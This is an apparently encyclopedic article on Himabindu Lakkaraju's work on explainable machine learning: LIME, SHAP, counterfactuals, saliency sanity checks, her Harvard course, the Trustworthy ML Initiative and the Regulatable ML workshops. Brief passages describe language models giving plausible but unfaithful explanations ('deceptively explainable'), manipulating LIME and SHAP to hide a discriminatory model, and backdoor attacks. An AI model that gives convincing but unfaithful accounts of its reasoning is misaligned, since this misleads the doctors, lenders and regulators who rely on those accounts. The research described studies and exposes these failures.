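# Himabindu Lakkaraju's Trustworthy ML Initiative, Tutorials and Teaching

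## Explaining black-box models and the Harvard course, from 2019

Himabindu Lakkaraju is a computer scientist at Harvard University who studies how to explain the predictions of machine learning models and when those explanations mislead people. Since 2019, Lakkaraju has also worked to build up the field by teaching a graduate course, co-founding a community called the Trustworthy ML Initiative, giving conference tutorials, and supervising students and postdocs.

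Lakkaraju earned a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Science, spent two years at IBM Research, and then did a PhD in computer science at Stanford from 2012 to 2018, according to the CV on which this outline is based. Lakkaraju joined Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow in November 2018 and became an assistant professor there in January 2020, with appointments in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. The work on models that people can read began before Harvard. In 2016, during the PhD, Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec published a method for learning interpretable decision sets, collections of separate if-then rules such as "if income is above this level and no payment is late, approve". The method looks for rules that classify well but are few, short and rarely overlapping, so that a person can check one rule without keeping all the others in mind.

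### The problem and two ways out

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications between 0 and 1, and lends only to people who score at least 0.9. An applicant who scores 0.8 wants to know why, and what would change the decision. The loan officer wants to know whether to overrule the score, and a regulator may want to know whether the model uses postcode as a stand-in for race. If the model is a black box, because it combines a thousand decision trees or because a vendor keeps the formula secret, none of them can answer these questions from the score alone.

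The bank could switch to an inherently interpretable model, such as a decision set or a short table of points, which anyone who wants an explanation can read. Or it could keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, a description of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. This keeps whatever accuracy the complex model has, and it works for outsiders who can query a model but not inspect its internals. But the description can be wrong about the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that is reason enough not to use explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

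Post hoc explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's behavior across all applicants, while a local one describes its behavior around a single applicant. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, debt might hardly matter for most applicants but still decide the outcome for one.

### LIME

The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too tangled to describe as a whole may look almost straight close up. Their procedure goes like this:

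1. Rewrite the input as a list of components that a person would recognise, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. In a loan file they could be facts such as "income in this band".
2. Make a large number of variants by switching random components off.
3. Get the black box's score for every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls away.
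5. Fit a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to those scores, so that errors on nearby variants cost more than errors on distant ones. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $z$ is a variant in its original form and $z'$ is the same variant as a list of ones and zeros. The squared term measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the original input. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, is a penalty on complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it a hard cap: no penalty up to $K$ words, and an infinite one beyond that. Nobody can solve this version exactly in reasonable time, so they first select $K$ features with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by ordinary least squares. With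 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. One image from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives a good example of why explanations are worth the effort. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the email headers, which could not be detected from the accuracy figure.

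LIME's weak point is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no short linear model may fit it, and they suggested reporting the quality of the fit with the explanation. They thought the method fairly robust to sampling noise, though *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The analyst also chooses $\sigma$, $K$ and the distance measure, largely by rule of thumb, and different choices can produce different explanations for the same applicant.

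### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tried to replace those rules of thumb with a principle. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the winnings when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's prediction as the winnings.

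Suppose the bank's model has two features, income and debt. Its score is 0.5, the average over all applicants, when neither is known. The score is 0.7 when only income is known, 0.4 when only debt is known, and 0.8, the applicant's actual score, when both are known.

| Order in which the features join | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 | 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 |
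| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Average | +0.3 | 0 |

So income gets 0.3 and debt gets 0, which together account for the whole change from 0.5 to 0.8. The model does use debt, though an applicant who reads this explanation would naturally conclude that it doesn't. Debt lowers the score by 0.1 on its own but raises it by 0.1 when added to this income, perhaps because borrowing by someone who can afford it counts as a sign of good credit. The two effects cancel in the average. A model that didn't use debt, and moved from 0.5 to 0.8 on income alone, would produce exactly the same explanation.

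For any number of features the average is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out feature $i$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. "Not knowing" a feature means averaging the model's output over the values it might take, given the features that are known.

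Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the analyst has chosen how to represent a missing feature, this is the only additive attribution with three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall (consistency). The theorem is an advance on picking parameters by feel, but it only singles out one way of dividing a prediction into a number per feature, and the loan example shows what any such division can lose.

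Cost is a more practical trouble. Two features have four subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose shortcut, Kernel SHAP, turns out to be LIME with different settings. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's distance weights with

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ the number switched on. With those weights the regression returns Shapley values, and analysts can estimate it from a sample of the subsets. They can simplify further by assuming that features vary independently of one another. Income and debt plainly don't, so the model ends up scoring imaginary applicants quite unlike anyone in its training data.

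### Counterfactual explanations

Neither method shows the applicant how to get from 0.8 to 0.9. The 0.3 for income reflects the difference between knowing this income and not knowing it, not the effect of earning more. A counterfactual explanation, or recourse, states what the person would have to change to get a different decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your yearly income had been 4,000 higher".

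The version that Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed looks for a new input $x'$ that makes $\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$ small, where $y'$ is the score the applicant needs and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the applicant's real circumstances. Raising $\lambda$ forces the score closer to the target. But the smallest change by this measure may not be one a person can make. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues pointed out that actions have knock-on effects. Taking a better-paid job raises income, but it also resets the time spent with the current employer, which may count against the applicant.

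### The Harvard course

Lakkaraju began teaching this material at Harvard in 2019, in what her CV calls the "first ever full-fledged course on this topic". Others had taught parts of it before. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Repository Entry for CS 236*, describes a module on interpretability and explanation in Harvard's 2017–18 graduate seminar on economics and computer science. In October 2018, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany began a course, MPI-SWS's *Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2018), that spent about seven weeks on fairness and interpretability together. Ito (2019), in *March 2019 Archives*, summarises an AI governance course, taught with the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, that covered explainability among other concerns. MIT CSAIL's *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* (2020) is closer in subject, but it was a seven-session practicum held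 in January 2020, after the Harvard course had begun.

If "full-fledged" means a whole term on explanation and little else, none of these disproves the claim. The claim is Lakkaraju's own, and it would be hard to settle because small graduate seminars often leave no public record.

The course has changed over time. Zhuanzhi's *Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, an undated repost of what appears to be the original description, lists healthcare and criminal justice as the main applications and links interpretability to causality, debugging and fairness. The stated goal is for decision makers to "correctly understand and consequently trust" models. By Spring 2023 the course had a new title, Harvard University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and its staff included two of Lakkaraju's postdocs, Jiaqi Ma and Suraj Srinivas. It now covered privacy, robustness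 and large language models as well as fairness, and its goal was to help people judge "if, when, and how much to rely on" a model. That seems a better goal, because someone who comes to understand a bad model ought to trust it less.

The 2023 schedule ran for 13 weeks and listed 49 main readings and 12 additional ones. Lakkaraju co-authored 12 of the 61.

| Week | Topic | Readings | Co-authored by Lakkaraju |
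|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Human factors | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Inherently interpretable models | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | Feature attributions | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Pitfalls and evaluation of feature attributions | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | Counterfactual explanations and recourse | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | Attention and concept-based explanations | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | Data attribution and interactive explanations | 4 | 1 |
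| 9 | Theory, and interpreting generative models | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | Robustness, privacy, fairness and unlearning | 5 | 3 |
| 11 | Mechanistic interpretability | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | Large language models | 5 | 0 |
| 13 | Other large models | 3 | 0 |

Students first read position papers on what "interpretable" could mean, then studies of how data scientists and other users work with explanations in practice. Week 3 covers models that need no separate explanation, including rule lists, the 2016 decision sets and networks that classify a case by its similarity to stored examples. LIME and SHAP, the popular explanation tools, do not appear until week 4. Week 5 covers how such methods fail and includes a paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on fooling both tools.

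Week 6 covers recourse, including the problem of keeping advice valid after the bank retrains its model. Week 7 again pairs a method with a rebuttal, this time within a single week. Students read a paper that explains medical coding decisions through attention weights (the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word), alongside *Attention is not Explanation*. Week 8 shifts from which features mattered to which training examples did. One reading applies the Shapley formula with training examples as the players.

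Week 9 covers theory, with papers showing that many explanation methods are variations on one procedure, much as Kernel SHAP is a variation on LIME. Week 10 covers conflicts between explanation and other things people want from a model. For example, recourse can leak information about people in the training data, and deleting one person's data can invalidate the advice another person received.

From week 11 the course covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside a neural network piece by piece, whereas LIME only queries the model from outside. One reading describes Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) so that researchers can check whether their methods recover that program. Students then study language models that write out their reasoning, where an explanation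 can easily be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, without being faithful. The last week covers image generators and the chess program AlphaZero.

These closing weeks fit the course less closely than the rest. The chain-of-thought paper in week 12, for example, is mainly about getting better answers from a language model by having it reason in steps, which has little to do with a loan officer's need to check a decision. That is understandable, since the course ran in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when there was much less to assign on explaining such models.

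Twelve of the course's 61 readings, about a fifth, are Lakkaraju's. Nine of them are in weeks 5, 6 and 10, which have only 20 readings in total. None is in the last three weeks, and none introduces a standard attribution method. They are mostly about testing explanations, making recourse reliable, and conflicts with privacy and fairness. Eleven of the twelve are dated 2020 or later, so the course and the research developed at the same time. The count is weak evidence of influence, since the instructor chose the list. But students were getting one research group's view of what goes wrong with explanations, along with a broad survey of everyone else's methods.

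Lakkaraju's CV lists the course as continuing, but the public course site stops at the Spring 2023 schedule. Her research has since moved towards the subject of week 11. ML Anthology's publication index, *Lakkaraju, Himabindu*, includes a 2026 paper on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily.

### The Stanford short course and use elsewhere

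A short course that the Stanford Center for AI Safety hosted in 2022 brought the material to far more people than a graduate seminar reaches. The videos come in five parts, which a listing at AUIS titles as motivation, inherently interpretable models, post hoc methods, evaluation, and the future of model understanding. Together they roughly condense the first half of the Harvard course. On the homepage, Lakkaraju puts the YouTube audience at over 90,000 views. The most recent talk on that page dates from November 2024, so the figure is probably about two years old. If it adds up all five parts, it averages 18,000 views a part and counts anyone who watched the whole series at least five times.

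Lakkaraju also taught an online Harvard programme on explainable AI for high-stakes decisions from 2020 to 2023, and gave guest lectures at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Cornell.

There is less evidence that other universities used the Harvard materials. The closest match is *COS 598*, a University of Maine course from Spring 2021 (Chen, 2021). It has the original Harvard title and a description with some nearly identical phrases, but doesn't credit Harvard. One lecture consists of the three papers from Harvard's first week, and the reading list includes the 2016 decision sets paper. But any course on the subject would assign most of the shared papers, and Chen put them in a different order, with LIME in the second week and rule-based models near the end. Chen may well have borrowed the wording of the description but designed the course independently. At Stanford, Guestrin (2022) credited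 a single image in the *CS229* lecture slides to a 2020 conference tutorial by Lakkaraju, Julius Adebayo and Sameer Singh, rather than to the Harvard course.

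## The Trustworthy ML Initiative, from 2020

In October 2020, Lakkaraju and eight colleagues emailed research mailing lists about the Trustworthy ML Initiative (TrustML). Unlike the Harvard course, it was open to anyone. Its main activity was an online seminar every two weeks.

Researchers from fields as different as machine learning, health policy and law had begun to work on trustworthy ML, and Lakkaraju, Hooker and colleagues thought the growth was causing trouble. There was too much to read, and work by early-career researchers was getting lost. Newcomers faced a huge body of earlier papers with no roadmap, so the field was becoming harder to enter. TrustML had four goals:

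- give newcomers easy access to the field's basic resources
- give early-career researchers a platform to show their work
- encourage discussion and debate about the latest research
- develop a community of researchers and practitioners

Nine people signed the email as "organizers and advisors": Lakkaraju, Sara Hooker of Google Brain, Sarah Tan of Facebook, Subho Majumdar of AT&T Labs Research, Chhavi Yadav and Kamalika Chaudhuri of UC San Diego, Jaydeep Borkar of Pune University, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and Kush Varshney of IBM Research. They didn't specify who was an organizer and who was an advisor. Lakkaraju's name comes first, and her CV lists her as co-founder and chair. Khipu's *Sara Hooker*, a speaker biography, calls Hooker a co-founder too.

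### What "trustworthy" meant

The organisers defined trustworthy ML as research on models that are explainable, fair, privacy-preserving, causal and robust as well as accurate. For the bank in the earlier example, a fair model would not treat applicants worse because of their race, and a privacy-preserving one would not reveal whose records it learned from. A causal model would rely on what makes people repay, rather than on what merely correlates with repayment. A robust one would keep working when the economy changes or when someone tampers with an application.

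This list of good properties doesn't help a bank decide what to do when two of them conflict. In 2022 a TrustML reading group discussed a paper by Alon Jacovi and colleagues that starts from trust instead. Jacovi wrote in a summary for the Trustworthy ML Initiative that trusting an AI system means expecting it to keep some explicit or implicit contract, and that this trust can be warranted or unwarranted. Fairness and privacy are then terms that a contract might include, and the first question about a "trustworthy" model is which terms it is supposed to keep.

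The field already had conferences, including FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FORC (on the foundations of responsible computing). The Trustworthy ML Initiative described itself as complementary to them. That seems right, since those conferences select and publish papers once a year, while TrustML mostly gave people a place to hear about and discuss research.

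### The first year of seminars

Percy Liang of Stanford gave the first seminar, on robust machine learning, on 29 October 2020. AIhub's *Seminars 2020-2021*, a calendar of online AI talks, lists 24 TrustML sessions between then and mid-October 2021, close to the promised one a fortnight. It includes all 15 speakers named in the launch email. Some entries were provisional, so there may have been slightly fewer sessions. For example, Katherine Heller and Hoda Heidari are each listed twice, the first time without a title, perhaps because they postponed.

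Only a small part of the programme dealt with explaining models. Gautam Kamath spoke on private statistics, Sara Magliacane on causality, and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM on backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. At least three talks were close to Lakkaraju's subject. Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research spoke on making machine learning intelligible throughout its life cycle, Suresh Venkatasubramanian discussed the limits of Shapley values as explanations, and Cynthia Rudin asked whether simpler models exist.

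Five of the 24 sessions were "rising star spotlights" for students. AIhub's calendar names eight of the students, beginning with Irene Chen of MIT, on machine learning for healthcare, and Arpita Biswas of the Indian Institute of Science, on fair recommendations. A later session included Victor Farias of the Universidade Federal do Ceará in Brazil. Lakkaraju's CV also lists promoting researchers from underrepresented groups as an aim, which was not among the original four. The choice of speakers is some evidence of this aim, as is the launch email, which gave the starting time in Addis Ababa as well as in London and on the US Pacific coast.

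The effect of a spotlight on anyone's career is much harder to judge, because the organisers were looking for promising students, many of whom would probably have done well anyway. Audience size is also uncertain. The only figure on TrustML's events page is a limit of 100 people on Zoom, with a YouTube live stream for the overflow. The organisers evidently thought they might reach that limit, but the figure doesn't show how often they did.

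Between seminars, TrustML collected links to courses, textbooks and videos, and ran a mailing list and a Twitter account. According to the Trustworthy ML Initiative's contact page, researchers could publicise a paper by tagging the account or sending it a message. A separate resource site, the Trustworthy ML Initiative's *trustworthy ml resources*, has a different version of the four goals. It replaces debate and community with two more modest goals that an active Twitter account could largely meet: keeping readers up to date and highlighting research at conferences.

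### From lectures to mentoring

TrustML marked its first anniversary on 28 October 2021 with an online "un-symposium", held jointly with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and devoted mostly to discussion. Majumdar moderated a panel on interdisciplinary research that included Dietterich and Varshney. Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal institute then led a session on what goes wrong when companies try to apply trustworthy ML, with speakers from Facebook, Amazon and the open research group EleutherAI. Chirag Agarwal, then at Harvard, hosted a social event with separate rooms for interpretability, security, robustness, fairness and causal inference.

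In 2022 the organisers replaced the seminars with reading groups and mentorship events where students could hear about research careers from researchers. Lakkaraju moderated a conversation with Rudin, listed in AIhub's calendar for December 2021, and a panel of five professors on research and work-life balance in tenure-track jobs.

The reading groups were meant especially for newcomers, and the paper's lead author usually attended. They probably met the original goals better than the seminars had, because watching a lecture doesn't necessarily teach a student how to take part in a field, and basic questions are easier to ask in a small group that nobody is recording. The topics were still demanding. Five of the nine sessions on TrustML's events page were about causality, and one paired two technical papers on estimating causal effects.

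The next symposium, on 27 October 2022, opened with remarks by Lakkaraju. Hooker, who had moved to Cohere For AI, then moderated a panel on trustworthy ML "in a Time of Large Pre-trained Models". The organisers had noticed the change in their field before ChatGPT appeared about five weeks later. *Trustworthy AI in Context* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes the rise of large language models in 2022 as a turning point for research on trustworthy AI.

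The same symposium had a session of ten-minute talks for young researchers. The Trustworthy ML Initiative chose five speakers, and at least three of them already had ties to the organisers. Yadav had signed the launch email, Marta Lemanczyk was presenting the initiative's new community resources board that day, and Tessa Han was Lakkaraju's PhD student. The other two were Avijit Ghosh of Northeastern University and Harsh Raj of Delhi Technical University, who spoke on measuring the reliability of language models. Volunteers had some claim to a speaking slot, but students unknown to the group had the most to gain from one.

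TrustML did better at building a community, although some of that community already existed. Tan, Borkar, Yadav and Agarwal ran the *Trustworthy Machine Learning Social* (2022) at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, with Haohan Wang, who also moderated a session at the 2022 symposium. Several of them later worked together on regulation.

### The argument about regulation

The 2022 symposium appears to be TrustML's last major event. Lakkaraju's CV from late 2025 still lists her as chair, but of the combined "Trustworthy & Regulatable ML Initiatives," and most of the visible activity after 2022 is from the Regulatable ML initiative.

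Lakkaraju explained the interest in regulation in a *Community Perspective* interview with AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences fellowship programme that funds her work on explanations from large language models. She pointed to the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR), its AI Act, and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She said all three contain some form of a "right to explanation", under which a person affected by an automated decision can find out what caused it. Researchers could explain simple models easily enough, but they don't yet have tools that can provide such explanations for models with billions of parameters.

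The Blueprint was guidance, whereas the GDPR is law, but lawyers have long disagreed about how much explanation the GDPR requires. Settling that legal question would not solve the technical problem.

One of the interviewer's two objections was that people often make important decisions without explaining them, so it is unfair to expect more of machines. Lakkaraju replied that this depends on the setting. Colleges don't have to say much about whom they admit, but a hospital sued by a patient has to explain the treatment in detail. Scale matters too, since a bad decision-maker affects one university or hospital, while a bad tool could be standard across a state or country.

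The other objection was that a good decision matters more than knowing how someone reached it. She answered that explanations are most useful when a tool is good but not perfect, because a doctor or loan officer then has to know when to overrule it. The argument is strong, but it only works if the explanation is faithful, because a convincing account of the wrong reasons would make the doctor less likely to catch a mistake.

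Lakkaraju thinks that language models create this danger, and calls them "deceptively explainable". Doctors find a model's stated reasons convincing because they are the reasons a doctor would give. But when researchers change the features cited in the model's explanation, its output stays the same. She attributes this partly to the medical writing that models are trained on and partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. In her view, this makes a model produce whatever keeps people engaged. That is a slight overstatement, since raters usually judge the quality of an answer rather than how long it holds their attention. Still, a rater who can't see what the model computed has no way to reward a faithful explanation over one that only sounds right.

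Rudin's advice to use a readable model in the first place would avoid the problem for loan scores, but it doesn't help with a general-purpose language model because nobody has a readable substitute for one.

Lakkaraju called for more contact between AI researchers and policymakers, and for stronger incentives to seek it out. She said academics who meet policymakers have to wonder whether another machine learning paper would have counted for more, even if the meeting changed regulation. According to her CV, she spoke at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 and wrote a working paper with Venkatasubramanian and two students on putting the Blueprint into practice. In 2022 the US government selected her for its National AI Advisory Committee, but she could not serve because of her citizenship status.

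### The Regulatable ML workshops

Other researchers also worked on the idea of "regulatable" AI. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Brown and colleagues, 2023), by a group based mostly at the National University of Singapore, had already examined the technical side of regulation. Its first author, Xudong Shen, then helped to organise the first Regulatable ML workshop in December 2023 at NeurIPS, another of the main machine learning conferences. NeurIPS's *Regulatable ML* also lists Lakkaraju, Tan and Agarwal among the ten organisers. Jiaqi Ma, one of Lakkaraju's former postdocs, is listed first and also gave the opening remarks the following year.

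In a keynote titled *Designing ML Systems that can be Regulated*, Ghani (2023) argued that the normal habits of machine learning research and practice produce systems that are hard to regulate, and that people would have to work differently at every stage, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system.

The workshop Regulatable ML (2024) came close to the dialogue Lakkaraju had asked for. Reva Schwartz of NIST, the US standards agency, gave a talk, and a panel included people from Singapore's technology regulator and the Canadian and US AI safety institutes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke on how to regulate the most advanced models.

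Judging by their titles, only six of the 44 papers at NeurIPS's 2024 *Regulatable ML* workshop were about explanation or interpretable models. One of the six reports that explanations written by language models can make wrong answers more convincing, which is very close to Lakkaraju's worry. The other papers ranged from copyright and price-fixing by algorithms to ways of checking that countries keep international AI agreements.

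Dawn Song and Rishi Bommasani also led a session in 2024 called "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy". A 2025 article in *Science* with nearly the same title, "Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy", lists Bommasani first and Song last. Lakkaraju is eighth of its 17 authors, but the names in the middle are roughly alphabetical, so her position doesn't show how much she contributed. Three of her co-authors, Liang, Venkatasubramanian and Sanmi Koyejo, were on TrustML's seminar programme in its first year. The seminars may have helped bring the group together, though prominent researchers in such a small field would probably have met anyway.

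By 2025 the workshop had moved further from loan applicants and their rights. Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2025) invited work on confining AI agents so that they can't leak data or take unauthorised actions, on independent audits, and on who is liable when an agent causes harm. At the meeting on 7 December, Bengio presented a proposal for "Scientist AI" in *Technical safeguards from epistemically cautious AI* (2025), and Howarth spoke on privacy in *Observations at the Intersection of Privacy and Machine Learning* (2025). Agarwal moderated the panel, *The AI Wars* (NeurIPS, 2025), which included Ghosh, who had given a ten-minute talk at the TrustML symposium three years earlier. Lakkaraju's CV lists her as a workshop chair only for 2023 and 2024, so she may have handed the workshop over to younger colleagues by 2025.

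Regulatable ML is not on the preliminary list of 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) published in August. The organisers may not have applied, or NeurIPS may have turned them down, as it did nearly four in five proposals. Any new proposal would have needed a smaller team, because NeurIPS now allows at most eight organisers per workshop, and Regulatable ML had ten in 2023 and nine in 2024.

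## The conference tutorials, 2020 to 2023

Lakkaraju gave a tutorial on post hoc explanation at the NeurIPS conference in December 2020 with Julius Adebayo of MIT and Sameer Singh of UC Irvine. Singh had co-written the LIME paper, and Adebayo had led a study of explanations that fail. The three repeated the tutorial in 2021 at AAAI, another large AI conference, and at CPAIOR, a smaller one on optimisation. The NeurIPS version ran for 2 hours 46 minutes, according to *XAI Tutorials*, a repost of what looks like the presenters' own announcement. The AAAI version was a little over half as long and seems to have left out the part on language and images.

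### What counts as an explanation

Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh define an explanation as an "interpretable description of the model behavior" in *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, the slides for their NeurIPS tutorial. An explanation has to be faithful to the model and understandable to the user, and these two requirements conflict. If a bank gave a rejected applicant every parameter of its model, the explanation would be completely faithful but would not help the applicant. "Your income was too low" is easy to understand but may not be the actual reason for the rejection.

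For many models, even a good summary of the whole would be too complicated to follow, so the tutorial covered local methods as well as global ones.

| Scope | Kind of method | What it gives the user |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Feature importances, such as LIME and SHAP | A number for each feature of one case |
| Local | Rules | A condition that is enough to settle the prediction |
| Local | Saliency maps | A heat map of the pixels that mattered in an image |
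| Local | Prototypes and examples | The training examples that most influenced the result |
| Local | Counterfactuals | The changes that would flip the decision |
| Global | Collections of local explanations | A small, varied set of explained cases |
| Global | Representation-based methods | Whether a network relies on a human concept, such as a green background |
| Global | Model distillation | A simple model trained to imitate the black box |
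| Global | Summaries of counterfactuals | How the changes required differ between groups |

A local explanation helps someone check whether the model made one decision for the right reasons. A global explanation helps a regulator decide whether the bank should use the model, since nobody can read thousands of local explanations and spot a bias against one group. A summary of counterfactuals might show, for instance, that applicants in one group have to change far more about themselves to get a loan than applicants in another.

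### Testing whether an explanation is any good

Lakkaraju and colleagues separate three purposes an explanation might serve, each needing its own kind of test: understanding the model's behaviour, debugging it, and helping people make decisions.

To test explanations meant for understanding, researchers can delete the pixels an explanation ranks highest and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. If it barely falls, those pixels didn't matter much. Researchers can also ask people to predict what the model will do on new cases, with and without explanations. For debugging, they can show people explanations of a flawed model and see whether anyone notices the flaw. In a well-known example from the LIME paper, a classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. For decisions, researchers can measure whether explanations make people better at a task such as spotting fake online reviews.

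The presenters acknowledged weaknesses in these tests. The flaws that users have to find are often too obvious. Deleting pixels creates images unlike anything the model trained on, so its confidence may drop only because the images are unusual. Designers can tune a method to score well on an automatic metric. User study results depend on wording, layout and who takes part, and machine learning researchers have no training in running such studies.

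### Faithfulness

The tutorial then turned to four limits of post hoc explanations, beginning with faithfulness. A saliency map of a bird photo usually lights up the bird, which looks reassuring. But an edge detector also lights up the bird, and it knows nothing about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, came up with a way to tell the difference. They took a trained network and its saliency map for an image, and then destroyed what the network had learned:

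1. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and draw the map again.
2. Do the same to the next layer down, and keep going until the whole network is random.
3. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance.

A map that reflects what the network learned should change when the network's weights are randomized. The plain gradient map, which shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would move the model's score, did change. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided BackProp discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network, and Lakkaraju and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that it approximately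 reconstructs the input photo.

With integrated gradients, another popular method, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several layers had become random, but the signs were scrambled, so a pixel that had counted towards "bird" might now count against it. Most people looking at the picture would not notice that the signs had changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the task. The researchers put two objects in each image and trained a model to identify only one, so they knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both passed this version. This narrows the 2018 finding but doesn't overturn it. If a photo's map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't show what the trained network learned from that photo. Researchers still use the original test, for example in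 *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Fragility and stability

The second limit, fragility, is that people can manipulate explanations. The danger is greatest when whoever supplies the explanation has something to hide. For example, a lender could build a model that discriminates and make its explanations show no sign of it. Lakkaraju and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and most of the common saliency methods as vulnerable to at least one published attack.

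Explanations can also be unstable when nobody is tampering with them, which is the third limit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, a standard mathematical measure of how fast a function can change:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

$e(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, written as a list of attributions, and $x'$ runs over inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The formula finds the neighbour whose explanation differs most from that of $x$, relative to the distance between the two inputs. If two loan files are 0.05 apart and their explanations are 0.3 apart, the ratio is 6. No particular value counts as good, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods.

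Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found large differences between the explanations for nearly identical inputs, especially with LIME. In one case, they made a barely visible change to a photo of a bull mastiff. The model's confidence went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different.

The explanation may not be at fault in a case like this. A gradient map shows the model's exact slope at a point, so if the map jumps around, the slope does too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging the model may want to see this, but they think someone using the model to learn about the world needs something steadier. LIME's instability is harder to defend, because its results can also change with the random seed.

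Averaging helps limit the ratio. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad and a version of LIME, the ratio can never exceed $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. Doubling the spread halves the bound, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood and is less specific to the applicant who asked for it.

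### Usefulness, and the bail study

Even a faithful, stable explanation is worth little if people can't use it. Lakkaraju and colleagues collected mixed evidence on this fourth limit. LIME helped people predict a model's behavior on tabular data. But crowd workers shown the coefficients of a linear model for house prices couldn't use them to spot its mistakes. In a test with dog breeds, people who knew machine learning judged the model by its labels and gave little attention to the saliency maps. Data scientists trusted explanation tools they didn't understand, partly because the tools were publicly available. In a study of people working with an AI on question answering and sentiment analysis, explanations made little difference and sometimes hurt.

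The slides include a finding from Lakkaraju's own work that law students trusted a model 9.8 times more after seeing a misleading explanation. For *How do I fool you?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions and asked them which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students agreed that the model should not use race or gender. Their top choices were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

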